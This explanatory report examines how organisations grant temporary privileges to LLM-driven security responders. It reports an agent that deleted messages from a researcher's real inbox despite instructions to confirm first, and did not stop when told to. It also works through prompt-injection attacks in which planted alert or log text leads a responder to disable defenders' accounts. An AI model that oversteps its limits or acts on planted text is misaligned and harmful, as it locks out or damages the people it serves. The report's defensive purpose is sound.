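# Just-in-time elevation and short-lived credentials for automated security responders

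## Automated responders, their credentials and two kinds of attacker

Just-in-time elevation gives a person or program a higher permission only when a task requires it, and removes it after a set time. Short-lived credentials are digital proof of a permission that expires after minutes or hours, so a stolen copy soon stops working. Organisations adopted both to protect the accounts of human administrators, but security teams now give some of an administrator's powers to software that investigates alerts and acts on its findings. The protections need adapting for such software because an attacker can use it against its owners without stealing anything from it.

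### From alert to action

A security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for intruders, gets more alerts than its analysts can work through, and most are false alarms. An automated responder is software, often driven by a language model, that takes over part of this work. It investigates alerts and can take response actions through the interfaces of security tools.

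*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical design. A small program on each machine sends records of processes, log entries and file changes to a central manager. The manager correlates these records into an incident with a severity score and the name of the affected machine. A language model then works on the incident in a loop of reasoning and tool use, with limits on rounds and time, and returns an analysis and a list of intended actions. The manager turns each intended action into a command, and the program on the machine executes it.

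The investigation step matters because the same event can be harmful or harmless. *PocketAgents* (2026), which describes a library of defence agents, gives the example of a bulk data transfer, which may be theft on one machine and a scheduled backup on another. Each agent therefore receives a slice of telemetry (the stream of records that machines send in) and facts about the site, such as what each machine is for. An ordinary program shared by the agents must validate each report before it becomes an action.

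A responder's options depend on the platform it calls. Endpoint platforms, which monitor and control laptops and servers, let it kill a process, quarantine a file or cut a machine off from the network, which Microsoft calls "device contain". Identity platforms, which manage accounts and logins, let it suspend a user or end a session. The table of detectors in *BlueSTAR* (2026), an architecture for autonomous cyber defence, pairs a suspicious login pattern with killing the session or isolating the host, and a certificate issued from a misconfigured template with revoking it. Log-analysis platforms collect records from everywhere else and mostly act indirectly. The responder opens a case there or starts a playbook, a prepared sequence of steps that calls the other platforms. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) lists case management and playbooks among the functions of a platform that people and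 agents share.

These are commercial products, and some have acted on their own for years. Microsoft's automatic attack disruption, which can suspend a compromised account unprompted, uses decision trees, neural networks and small language models. The newer Microsoft Perception, announced in November 2026, includes agents for alert triage and attack investigation. Its playbooks can start automatically when an incident meets conditions the customer has set, but security teams must approve high-impact actions, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more*.

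### How a responder proves what it may do

To disable an account, the responder sends a request over the network to the identity platform, which decides whether to carry it out. That decision starts with an identity, a directory entry that represents one actor. People have user accounts. In Entra, Microsoft's directory, applications have service principals, and Microsoft has added agent identities for AI agents. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray* (2026) explains that agent identities let an organisation distinguish a person's actions from those an agent takes on that person's behalf.

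An administrator then assigns a role to the identity. A role is a named set of permissions, and a permission is the right to perform one kind of operation, such as disabling user accounts. People also get permissions through roles. To configure automatic attack disruption, a staff member needs one of several roles that Microsoft lists, such as Security Administrator or Security Operator.

When the responder starts work, it proves its identity with its root credential, the longer-lived secret, key or platform identity that an agent uses to obtain new access tokens. (With a platform identity, the cloud platform confirms the identity of the software running on it, so nobody has to store a password.) The responder presents the root credential to the identity provider, the service that handles logins for the directory, and receives an access token. The token is a signed, expiring object that identifies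 the caller and lists its permissions. The responder attaches it to each call, and the receiving service checks the signature, expiry time and permissions before performing or refusing the operation. Once the token has expired, the responder uses its root credential to get another, without human involvement.

Anyone who holds an ordinary token can use it, but a certificate-bound token also requires a private key. Even a genuine token may not show who chose an action or whether policy allows it. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) separate authentication, which establishes who is calling, from authorization, which determines whether policy allows this particular action. They also observe that the actor that chooses an action, the user who asked for the task, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives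 the call may be four different things. For example, according to Microsoft's documentation, when Defender for Identity disables an account, it acts by default under the built-in system account of the domain controller, the server that manages a Windows network's logins. The action is therefore carried out under a different identity from that of the person or software that decided on it.

### Standing access

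Standing access is permission that can be used at any time without a further step. It is the easiest arrangement to set up, and Okta's *AI agents are not service accounts* (2026) describes how many teams end up with it by giving an agent a service account or a shared key, storing the key in a configuration file, and shipping the project.

The case against standing access predates AI agents and is mainly about theft. If an administrator needs a powerful role for one hour a week but holds it permanently, a thief can exploit it during any of the week's 168 hours. Companies therefore began having administrators activate a role when they need it and lose it afterwards. Okta advises companies to issue access for the session and "leave nothing to steal when the session ends". Theft does more damage when several agents share a key, because one leaked file then exposes every system that any of them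 can reach.

Okta sells products of this kind, so there is reason to discount its claim that existing tools will largely work for agents too, but its worked example is useful. A security analyst signed in with a second factor and asked an agent to investigate a production server. The agent exchanged that login for a token that identified both the analyst and itself. A privileged-access system checked the token against policy and issued a certificate for that session only. A gateway used the certificate on the agent's behalf, so the agent never held a credential it could read. The system also created an account on the server for the session and removed it at the end. Getting from the analyst's browser to a command line on the server took 37 seconds.

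In that demonstration, a person started the session, and the agent's access ended when the session did. A responder that handles alerts day and night has few idle hours during which its access could be removed, so the argument based on the administrator's 167 unused hours is considerably weaker here.

### The confused deputy

A second weakness, unrelated to how long a permission lasts, is that someone can trick a program into using its own authority on their behalf. Such a program is called a confused deputy. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) first described the problem, using an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

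Tymshare's compiler recorded statistics on its own use, so the company gave it a licence to write files in its home directory, which also held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had a licence to write in that directory. The user himself never had the right to write to that file.

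Hardy considers the obvious fixes and rejects them. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in its own directory, but somebody might have a legitimate reason to write there. It could refuse the name of the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files. Hardy says the compiler "serves two masters" because it has authority from both the user who runs it and its own licence, and it has no way to state which it is using for a given write. His remedy is the capability, a reference that both names a file and grants access to it. A user could then give the compiler capabilities only for files he had the right to write to.

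Surapani and colleagues classify prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a language model reads, as a variant of the confused deputy in which untrusted content gains a human's authority. One of their examples is an email inbox, which an agent needs permission to read but which also contains text written by strangers. A responder's alert queue is riskier than an inbox because its purpose is to record attackers' activity. A language model receives both its task and its evidence as text and has to infer which is which, whereas the compiler in the original confused deputy example received the file name in a place meant for file names.

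### What planted text does to a security agent

*StateFence* (Dai and Guerra-Manzanares, 2026) measures how often this goes wrong. It compares each model's answers on SOC cases with known answers before and after misleading text is planted in alerts, logs, tickets, search results or stored notes. Some of the planted text was an open command, and some looked like routine operational prose. The clearest results come from triage, where the model assigns a severity to an alert. With no defence, 12 to 16 of the 64 answers per model (18.75 to 25 per cent) went from right to wrong, depending on the model. The paper also reports an "attack success" rate of up to 56.25 per cent, but this counts every wrong answer on poisoned evidence, including cases the model also got wrong on the clean version.

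Newer models may resist better than these four (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4 Fast and Qwen3-32B). Dai and Guerra-Manzanares also ran gpt-5.4 on publicly available SOC data behind three off-the-shelf filters, and 12.5 to 17.19 per cent of the pairs still flipped. When they only stripped suspicious text from the triage evidence, the flip rate of the four models rose to between 28.12 and 34.38 per cent, which they attributed to the loss of context the models needed.

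A wrong severity label does not by itself disable an account. When the task was to recommend a response, the same undefended models failed on only 6.25 to 12.5 per cent of the poisoned cases, and nothing carried the recommendations out. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to action. Three small open models chose tools for network-operations tasks after reading tickets, alerts and logs that contained planted text. Across 240 attacks, the models chose an unsafe action 82.5 per cent of the time, or 25.63 per cent when the prompt included a safety instruction. Neither figure is a fair estimate for a commercial responder, because half of the attacks were crude and the models, at seven or eight billion parameters, are much weaker than those a vendor would sell for this work. But planted text in a ticket can probably still determine which tool a commercial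 responder uses, as well as what it concludes.

### The thief and the manipulator

An attacker can misuse a responder's powers in two ways, which call for different defences. A credential thief copies the responder's token or secret and uses it from elsewhere. This usually requires breaking into something first, but afterwards the thief needs nothing from the responder. He can make any call the permissions allow, in any order, until the token expires or someone revokes it. If he took the root credential, he can also fetch new tokens. Defenders can look for the responder's credential being used where the responder does not run.

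The manipulator only needs the agent to read his text. Logs record much of what outsiders type and send, so he can often write into the evidence without breaking into anything. Koutidis and colleagues assume an attacker who controls one log source and the content of requests to monitored services, and whose goals include triggering a response against a harmless machine or user. A manipulated agent acts on instructions or false facts that an attacker placed in the data it reads, but it uses its own valid credentials, so its calls come from the right machine, under the right identity, with a genuine token.

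False facts planted by an attacker deserve as much attention as planted instructions. *PocketAgents* acknowledges that poisoned telemetry can change which users or machines look suspicious, even when the software around the model permits only approved kinds of action. An agent that reasons soundly from such records will pick the wrong target, and a filter that searches for planted commands will miss the false records because they contain none.

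The manipulator gets in easily but has less control, because he has to get a model to choose the action he wants, and it may not do so. He also cannot go beyond what the responder is able to do. Koutidis and colleagues narrow this further by limiting their model to a short list of actions, including blocking an address and disabling a user, and by checking the form of every argument. They acknowledge that an attacker can still influence the choice of action and argument. In Okta's demonstration, the agent reliably refused to read the server's password file. After a few attempts, it agreed to analyse a map of a process's memory, which sounds like ordinary forensic work, but an operating system rule stopped it. A plausible reason was enough to get the agent to agree, though the requests came from a tester and not from planted text.

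Narrower permissions help against both attackers, but a responder that could not disable accounts would be of little use. Help Net Security notes that an agent with entirely appropriate access can still encounter a malicious instruction in a document. Expiry works better against a thief than against someone manipulating the agent. If a token lasts ten minutes, a thief who copied only the token loses access within ten minutes, while a manipulated agent fetches a new one.

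### A running example

Suppose a responder handles 200 alerts a day and can make one response call a second. It is allowed to disable user accounts and isolate machines. An attacker already inside the network plants text in an alert to make the responder disable the defenders' accounts, so that they can't remove him. These figures are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy, and they don't describe any particular product.

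Two hundred alerts a day, spread evenly, is one every 7.2 minutes, so the responder may need its powers at any hour. The poisoned alert is half a per cent of the alerts it reads that day. At one call a second, the responder can disable 60 accounts a minute. It could disable the accounts of a 30-person security team (another assumption) in half a minute, well before the next alert was due.

In principle, staff can reverse each of these actions. They can re-enable a disabled user or release a contained device from a console, as Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* describes for its own products. In the example, however, the responder has just locked out those staff and may have isolated their machines as well.

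A credential thief could target the same accounts by copying the responder's token and making the calls from his own computer. He would not have to write a convincing alert. He might also work faster, because the responder's limit of one call a second would not apply to him, though the identity platform could still slow him down if it enforced its own limit.

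## Role activation, and whether software can take the steps

The responder in the running example can disable accounts at any time, even when it has no alert to handle. Microsoft Entra's Privileged Identity Management (PIM) lets organisations avoid giving human administrators this constant access. An administrator can instead activate a role for an hour or two when they need it. Whether a responder can do the same depends on whether software can complete PIM's activation steps and on the kind of identity the software runs under.

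### How a person activates a role

PIM works with Entra roles, which cover the directory (such as user accounts and sign-in rules), and with Azure roles, which cover resources in Microsoft's cloud, such as servers and key stores. It also manages group membership. The procedure is much the same for all three.

An administrator first gives someone an eligible assignment, which lets the person activate a role but doesn't give them the role until they do. In an example from Microsoft's guide to managing Entra roles by script, the administrator makes a user named Requestor1 eligible for ten hours and later extends this to a day. To use the role, Requestor1 signs in and sends an activation request, specifying the role and the part of the directory it should cover, giving a written justification, and asking for one hour.

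Depending on how the organisation has configured the role, PIM may then require multifactor authentication, which adds a second proof of identity (such as a code from a phone) to the password. It may also hold the request until a designated approver accepts it. Requestor1's request doesn't need approval, and PIM completes it in two seconds. The role would expire after an hour, but Requestor1 gives it up after about five minutes, which is also the shortest assignment Microsoft allows. Requestor1 remains eligible and can activate the role again until the eligibility expires or an administrator removes it.

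### Eligible, time-bound and permanent assignments

Role assignments differ in whether the holder must take any steps before using the role, and in whether the assignment has an end date. Microsoft's *Eligible and time-bound role assignments in Azure RBAC* defines each combination. A permanent active assignment is standing access: its holder can use the role at any time, with no end date. A time-bound active assignment also requires no steps but works only between two dates, which might suit a contractor who stays for three months. An eligible assignment like Requestor1's can also be permanent or time-bound, so a person might stay eligible for years but hold the role for only a few hours during that time.

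Microsoft states that someone who activates an eligible role gets the same access as a permanent holder, and that the only difference is that some people don't need that access all the time. Any protection PIM gives therefore comes from the hours when the role is inactive and from the checks at activation.

An administrator can also skip eligibility and assign an active role directly, with an end time. The recipient doesn't have to take any steps, which makes this option relevant to software.

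### Service principals and Azure roles

For Azure roles, Microsoft says that administrators can't create eligible assignments for applications, service principals or managed identities "because they can't perform the activation steps". (A managed identity is a service principal whose credentials Azure looks after.)

The explanation is only partly convincing. Software clearly can't complete multifactor authentication, which checks that a person is present with a device, but the other steps are less of an obstacle. Requestor1 activated the role with a script, a language model can write a justification as fluently as a person, and an approver can agree to a program's request as easily as to a colleague's. Organisations can also leave multifactor authentication off. Microsoft could presumably have let service principals activate roles that don't require it, so the restriction looks more like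 a decision about what PIM is for than a technical limit.

The restriction also applies only to eligible assignments. A time-bound active assignment involves no activation steps, so Microsoft's reason doesn't apply to giving one to a service principal. An administrator or another program could therefore assign a responder a role for an hour when an incident required it. However, the other program would need the right to assign roles, which is more dangerous than the right to disable accounts. An attacker who took over that program could give himself almost any role.

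### Entra roles and agent identities

It is less clear whether service principals can activate Entra roles. Microsoft's scripting guide gives users and groups as examples of who can hold an eligible assignment, and describes activation as something users do. The guide doesn't explicitly rule out service principals, as the statement about Azure roles does, though it would be surprising if they could activate Entra roles when they can't activate Azure ones.

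An organisation can't get round the problem by making a group eligible for a role and putting the agent in it. A group can hold an Entra role on behalf of its members if an administrator has marked it as role-assignable, but Microsoft doesn't let agent identities join role-assignable groups. Agent identities can't hold custom roles either, so an organisation can't give its responder a role built with exactly the permissions it needs.

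Microsoft also restricts which built-in roles an agent identity can hold, however the role is assigned. It rules out Global Administrator, Privileged Role Administrator and User Administrator. Its list of permitted roles includes Security Reader but not Security Administrator or Security Operator, which people use to configure automatic attack disruption. The list does include a powerful role, Exchange Administrator, which controls an organisation's email system.

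A second set of blocks applies to Microsoft Graph, the programming interface through which software reads and changes the directory. Even with an administrator's consent, an agent identity can't have User.ReadWrite.All, a permission that gives full control of every user account. Microsoft's reason is that such powers "assume a human administrator with careful intent".

Under these limits, the responder in the running example couldn't use the User Administrator role or User.ReadWrite.All to disable accounts if it had an agent identity. It would need a narrower permission that Microsoft allows agents to hold. If there were none, its owners might leave it on an ordinary service principal, to which the agent-specific blocks don't apply. It would then have the stronger permission as standing access, under a type of identity with fewer safeguards.

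The blocks limit what each agent can do, but not how many agents a thief can act as. Organisations create agent identities from a template called a blueprint. Compass Security (2026), a firm that tests organisations' defences, explains that the blueprint holds the credentials, while permissions are assigned to each identity. A thief who steals a blueprint's credentials may therefore be able to act as every agent made from it.

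### The user accounts that agents can have

Some services accept only users, so Microsoft also lets an organisation create a user account for an agent. The account can have a mailbox and take part in chats, and its tokens identify it as a user. Since PIM is built for users, such an account might seem able to activate roles through it.

Giving the agent a user account doesn't help much with role activation. According to Microsoft, the account can't have a password or a passkey (a cryptographic key used instead of a password). Its only credential is its link to the parent agent identity, and Microsoft restricts interactive sign-in, so the agent has no obvious way to answer a multifactor prompt. The account also can't hold privileged administrator roles or join role-assignable groups. Even if Privileged Identity Management (PIM) accepted it as eligible for some minor role, it still couldn't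 get the roles that organisations use PIM to protect.

### An agent whose role had expired

Microsoft has already had to deal with an agent that depended on role activation, the Conditional Access optimization agent. Conditional Access is the part of Entra that sets conditions for signing in, such as passing multifactor authentication or using a company device. The agent scans the directory for new users and applications that no Conditional Access policy covers, and proposes changes. It runs unattended, as an automated responder does, although it doesn't respond to incidents.

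The agent originally ran under the identity of the person who set it up. Microsoft warns against using an account that needs role activation for this, because the account may lack the necessary permissions when the agent starts. The agent runs every 24 hours, so an administrator who activated a role in the morning to set it up would no longer hold that role at the next run unless they reactivated it, and the run would show as "Fail". Normal practice doesn't allow activations long enough to avoid this. Compass Security recommends a maximum of 10 to 12 hours even for less sensitive roles.

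Microsoft's remedy was to remove the agent and set it up again from an account with standing permissions. An organisation that had worked to remove standing access from its staff therefore had to make an exception for the account that ran the agent. The arrangement also made the records less clear, because the audit log associated the agent's actions with the person who had enabled it.

New installations avoid this by running under an agent identity, as Microsoft's *Conditional Access Optimization Agent Settings* explains. Existing installations can switch to an agent identity but can't switch back. Entra automatically assigns the new identity eleven permissions. Ten let it read data such as policies, user records and audit logs. The eleventh lets it create Conditional Access policies in report-only mode, in which Entra records what a policy would have done without enforcing it. By default,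 the agent can't create these policies. If an administrator changes that setting, someone still has to approve a report-only policy before it takes effect.

Microsoft fixed the failed runs by removing the need for activation. The agent has standing but very limited access, and a person makes the consequential decision. An attacker who misled the agent could get it to make a bad recommendation or, at worst, create a policy that does nothing until an administrator turns it on. The same design would suit a responder that only investigates and recommends, but not one that must isolate a machine at three in the morning, because that responder needs permission to make changes when it acts.

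### Access packages

Microsoft lets agents request more access through access packages. An access package is a bundle of permissions that an organisation defines once and hands out on request, with an expiry date. For agents, a package can contain security group memberships, API permissions and Entra roles from the permitted list. It can't contain roles inside individual applications, SAP systems or SharePoint Online sites. Ordinary service principals can also receive packages, under a separate policy, although they can't become eligible for Azure roles through PIM.

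An agent can request a package itself through the programming interface, or its sponsor can request one for it. The sponsor is a person whom the organisation holds responsible for the agent's access. If the sponsor leaves, Microsoft transfers that responsibility to their manager. An administrator can also assign a package directly. Whoever sets up the package chooses one, two or three stages of approval for requests and names the approvers at each stage.

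The same administrator decides how long the access lasts. As the end date approaches, Entra notifies the sponsor, who can request an extension if the policy permits one. An extension may require new approval. If the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses access on the end date.

Whether this removes standing access depends on what happens before that date. Suppose an organisation gives the responder in the running example a package that lasts 90 days. The responder can use the permissions at any time in that period without a further step. It will read 18,000 alerts, with its full permissions available during every one. A thief who copies its root credential on the second day has 88 days to use it, if nobody notices. By the ordinary definition, this is standing access with an end date, and it corresponds to what PIM calls a time-bound active assignment.

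The end date is still useful. Teams forget about the agents they built after a project finishes, and permissions without an expiry date stay in place until somebody removes them. With an access package, access ends unless somebody extends it. This is a good remedy for neglect, but an attack on an agent that its owners are actively using is a different problem.

An agent could request a package for an individual incident, and a short enough expiry would make the result resemble just-in-time elevation. But Microsoft presents packages as a way to standardise access for many similar agents, such as a customer support fleet, and the reminders and extensions rely on a person having time to consider a renewal. A responder that had to pass one to three approval stages for each urgent alert would often be waiting.

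### Google Cloud's approach

Unlike PIM, Google Cloud's Privileged Access Manager lets software activate roles. It uses an entitlement where PIM uses an eligible assignment. The entitlement specifies which roles are available, who may request them, the maximum duration of a request, and whether a justification or approval is required. A successful request produces a grant, which gives the requester those roles for the chosen time. Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview* says the service supports every type of identity, including agent identities, and recommends letting service accounts (Google's identities for software) and agents "self-elevate" instead of giving them roles permanently.

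A program can complete the whole process. Google Cloud's *Request temporary elevated access with Privileged Access Manager* describes how to request access through a web console, a command line or a programming interface. The justification is free text. If the entitlement requires approval and nobody decides within 24 hours, the request expires. Google Cloud's *Create entitlements in Privileged Access Manager* describes an option to activate access without approvals, so that the requester's own call is enough. Administrators can set the maximum length of a grant from 30 minutes to seven days.

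Google's service differs from Azure's mainly in what it checks at activation. PIM can require evidence that a person is present, and Microsoft excludes identities that couldn't supply it. Google's basic checks are that the identity is on the entitlement's list and that any required approvers agree, and these checks work as well for software as for people.

In Google Cloud, an administrator can also let service accounts and agent identities approve grants, for example after checking that a matching ticket exists. Google Cloud's *Configure Privileged Access Manager settings* describes this setting as off by default, and the feature is still in preview. With it on, one agent could request a role and another could approve it without any person taking part. Such an approval provides less protection if the second agent relies on evidence that an attacker could have written.

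The service has practical limits for incident response. Google lists emergency access for incident responders among its uses, but a successful request may take a few minutes to take effect because the service adds a temporary rule to the cloud resource's access policy. An intruder can do a lot in that time. The grants also cover only Google Cloud roles, so they would help a responder that changes settings on a virtual server there but not one that disables accounts in Entra.

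### A role that its holder can activate alone

An eligible role that needs no one else's approval is a difficult case for just-in-time elevation. It isn't formally standing access, because the holder must activate it before using it. But the holder can do that at any time and enter any reason, and Requestor1 could have done it in two seconds at any point in the day.

When a person activates a role, whether the activation step stops an attacker depends on what it requires. SpecterOps, which makes BloodHound, a tool that maps how an attacker could gain privileges, treats eligibility for a role as a route to it, because an attacker who compromises an eligible user might activate the role. Multifactor authentication should stop an attacker who has only a password, but Compass Security found that it can fail against one who has stolen tokens from a session in which the administrator had already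 passed the check. PIM's built-in requirement can accept that earlier check, letting the attacker activate the role without a prompt.

Compass Security also shows that a thief with a long-lived token may not need to activate the role himself. He can wait for the administrator to activate it, then exchange the stolen token for a new one that carries the added permissions. PIM protects activation but doesn't end existing sessions. An organisation can require a fresh login for each activation, which makes it much harder for the thief to activate the role himself, although Entra doesn't ask again within five minutes of the last login.

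A similar problem could arise with software in Google Cloud. Because a grant attaches the role to an identity, a thief who already had a working token for the responder would probably gain the extra powers as soon as the responder elevated itself. The thief could also request a grant directly if the stolen credential allowed calls to the elevation service. If it didn't, and the responder rarely needed the role, just-in-time elevation would limit the thief to using the extra powers during the responder's occasional grants.

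Self-activation offers much less protection against a manipulated agent. Suppose an attacker's planted text persuades the responder that the accounts of the security team's 30 members are compromised. The responder requests the role, explains that it needs to contain an account takeover, and is granted the role. Half a minute later, the responder has disabled the accounts. Activation has delayed the attack by a few minutes at most, and proof of the requester's identity wouldn't have stopped it.

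Entra logs role activations by default and can be set to notify staff of each one, so a request at an odd hour might attract attention. But if a responder activates its role many times a day, one more notification is unlikely to stand out. Narrow entitlements help more. In Google's service, an administrator can attach conditions to a role, such as a limit on the resources it covers, and the responder can't remove them, whatever reason it gives for its request.

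Requiring someone else's approval would address the weakness more directly, but the usual advice for people doesn't fully apply to automated responders. Compass Security recommends approval for the most powerful roles, which administrators need only for short, specific tasks. It advises against routine approval for roles in daily use, such as those a service desk uses to manage user accounts, because constant requests tire the approvers and add little security. A responder that disables accounts uses a daily role, but at one call a second it can do damage much faster than service desk staff could by hand.

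## Human approval of an agent's request

An approval gate is a step at which a person or a rule must agree before an elevation or an action goes ahead. With a human gate, a responder can still ask for a role at any time, but it gets nothing until somebody says yes. The argument for such a gate has four premises:

1. The approver sees the request before the harm happens.
2. The approver has evidence that doesn't come from the agent.
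3. The approver has time to judge.
4. The approver refuses bad requests.

If all of these conditions hold, an attacker who manipulates the agent gains nothing from any request he has it make. But each condition can fail, and the need for independent evidence is especially hard to meet when the agent has been manipulated.

### What the approver agrees to

When the identity platform enforces approval, the approver sees the request before the responder acts, because the responder lacks the permission until someone agrees. If the approval requirement is only an instruction to the model, the agent can act without asking. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told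 it to.

Even when approval is enforced, the approver may see very little of what the agent will do. In PIM, the approver agrees to a role rather than to each action taken with it. The sample request in Microsoft's guide for approvers is for one role across the whole directory for five and a half hours. At one call a second, the responder in the running example could make 19,800 calls in that time, all approved in advance. Senior administrators can remove an active role, but the responder could disable the security team's accounts before the administrators react.

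An organisation can instead ask for approval of each action. This shows the approver more, but an action that looks harmless can still be part of a harmful series. (Whether the system then carries out the action that the person approved is a separate problem.) *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send an outside auditor only summary totals. Planted text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user allowed the tool and the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable, so nothing in the request reveals the problem. A manipulated responder could similarly ask to disable one account at a time. Each request would look routine, and the approver would have to remember the earlier ones to notice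 that the security team was losing its access.

### A justification written from poisoned data

The approver sees the requester's identifier, the justification they entered when activating the role, and fields for a ticket number. In Microsoft's sample, the justification is "test" and the ticket fields are empty.

Suppose the organisation in the running example puts its responder behind a gate with the same fields. (It might have to build one, given the limits on agents in PIM.) The responder has read the planted alert and believes it. The approver would then see something like this:

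| What the approver reads | Where it came from | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Requester: the incident responder | The identity platform | Nothing, because the identity is genuine |
| Role: disable user accounts, whole directory, one hour | The responder's choice | The list of accounts it means to disable |
| Reason: account takeover in progress, 30 accounts compromised, contain at once | The responder, from the planted alert | Sign-in records, or a call to some of the 30 people |
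| Ticket number | A ticket the responder opened about the same alert | The origin of the text in that alert |

The justification is unreliable because the responder wrote it from the data that misled it. It may look normal, since it matches the responder's assessment of the situation. The ticket number makes matters slightly worse because it looks like a second source but leads back to the same alert.

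The easiest independent fact to check is the list of names. An approver who saw it would probably recognise the whole security team, and one who didn't know them could compare the list with the staff directory. The approver can then check the sign-in records, provided that the attacker can't write to them. Even then, the attacker could create genuine failed logins by typing wrong passwords for all 30 accounts, so the approver should look for successful logins from unfamiliar places. A phone call takes longer but is harder to fake. None of these facts appears on the form, so an approver who uses only the form is relying entirely on the agent's claims.

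There is some evidence that people make worse decisions when they rely on a manipulated model. *The Illusion of Choice* describes a controlled experiment in which people, and AI agents acting for others, made decisions with help from a model that looked up documents. Poisoned documents, combined with hidden instructions to slant the presentation of the evidence, reduced the accuracy of people's decisions by up to 50 percentage points and of agents' decisions by up to 28. The effect should be smaller for an attacker who can only write to a log, because he can poison what the model reads but can't give it the hidden instructions.

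Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people ordinary tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or handling email, with an agent that the researchers had compromised. Only 8.6 per cent perceived the attack. Participants with an IT background were often more susceptible, which Li and colleagues attribute to trusting the agent's process and paying less attention to its content. The participants were trying to finish a task, and nobody had asked them to check the agent. Approvers are there to check the agent, so they may well do better, but the result for participants with an IT background is a reason not to assume that technical staff are immune.

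Withholding the agent's account from a reviewer can keep it from swaying the decision. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, a second model that allows or blocks the actions of the company's coding agent in place of the user. The classifier gets the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's prose, which the agent could use to persuade it to make a bad decision, or the results of the agent's tools, which could contain planted text. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what users had asked for.

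The same approach is harder to apply to a security responder. A reviewer can compare a coding agent's actions with the user's request. If a file contains an instruction to send passwords to an outside address and the agent tries to follow it, the reviewer can see that the command conflicts with the request without reading the file. A responder has the general task of containing attacks, and disabling accounts is a normal part of it. Whether a particular account should be disabled depends on facts about that account, so an approver who ignores the responder's explanation needs evidence from another source, which requires extra work or a better approval screen.

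Hossain and colleagues built such a screen. A recorder outside the model logs each tool call and tracks which file or record came from which, so the approver sees what the action would do and the events that led to it. In the running example, this kind of screen could show that all 30 accusations came from one alert, but not that the alert was false, because the recorder only logs that the responder read it.

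### How long approvers have, and how fast intruders move

PIM gives approvers 24 hours to answer, and organisations can't change the limit. If nobody answers, the requester has to submit a new request. Microsoft's updates of 24 April 2026, listed in the change tracker *Cross-tenant group sync, Account Discovery, and automatic passkey campaign updates* (2026), give this limit for both Entra roles and Azure roles, and Microsoft's approval page still had it in July. Many approvers presumably answer well before the deadline.

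Approvers first have to learn that a request is waiting. According to Microsoft's *Email notifications in PIM*, 90 per cent of approval emails take three to ten minutes to arrive, and for 1 per cent of customers they can take up to 15. Organisations can't use Microsoft Graph to push PIM events to a chat channel or pager as they happen, because Graph's change notifications don't cover PIM. Machavarapu (2026), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, confirmed this to a customer. Approvers can see pending requests before the email arrives only if they check the admin centre.

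The usual measure of an intruder's speed is breakout time, the interval between first getting into a network and moving on to other machines in it. CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminal intruders at 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest case it observed at 27 seconds. *Breakout time shrinks*, a news report on the same figures, adds that the average was 65 per cent faster than the year before, and that in one case data theft began four minutes after first access. CrowdStrike sells protection against intruders, so it has a reason to stress their speed.

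The 24 hours an approver has to respond is about 50 times the average breakout time. An email that takes ten minutes to arrive uses up a third of the average breakout time, and some of that time has already passed before the alert. In the 27-second case, the intruder would have moved to another system before any email arrived, however quick the approver was.

Reading the request takes little of this time. The reviewers that Hossain and colleagues tested took a median of 16 seconds with a bare prompt and 39 seconds with a full log of events. But those reviewers had everything on the screen. An approver who opens the sign-in records and calls a colleague might need, say, five minutes. If every one of the responder's 200 daily alerts led to a request, checking them properly would take nearly 17 hours of somebody's time each day. If one alert in ten did, it would take an hour and 40 minutes,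 which a team could manage if someone is on duty at night.

When an attacker has manipulated the responder into asking to disable accounts, delay does no harm, because the accounts stay enabled until someone approves the request, and the attack fails if nobody answers. But a slow answer to a genuine request leaves an intruder free to move. The approver doesn't know which kind of request it is, and the attacker can write urgency into the alert. Someone who reads that an intruder is spreading through 30 accounts will want to answer within seconds and will probably skip the phone call to verify it.

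### How often people refuse

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading requests after seeing too many. The best-known figure on it is that users approved 93 per cent of permission prompts in Claude Code, which by default asked them before it ran commands or changed files. That figure comes from Anthropic's account of its classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97 per cent.

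Neither number shows that users approve dangerous requests, because nearly all the requests may have been safe. Suppose ten of 1,000 requests are harmful. A careful user who refuses those ten, and another 60 for other reasons, approves 93 per cent. So does a user who refuses 70 at random, but on average he catches fewer than one of the harmful requests. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite the figure in arguing that users tend to grant broad increases in authority to get on with their work. The figure is consistent with that view but can't establish it.

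Anthropic also reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code shows them before it starts work. They may reject some plans as a matter of taste, but the difference suggests that the same people read a proposal more closely when it comes once and describes the whole job.

Experiments can show how often people refuse bad requests, which approval rates can't, because the researchers know which requests are bad. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6 per cent of these commands. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

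A security team might do better than this. The testers worked in a test environment with no code of their own at risk, and they may have guessed that nothing bad could happen. Anthropic was also arguing for switching its users to the classifier. But low stakes alone can't easily explain the drop over the session, since the stakes were just as low at the start.

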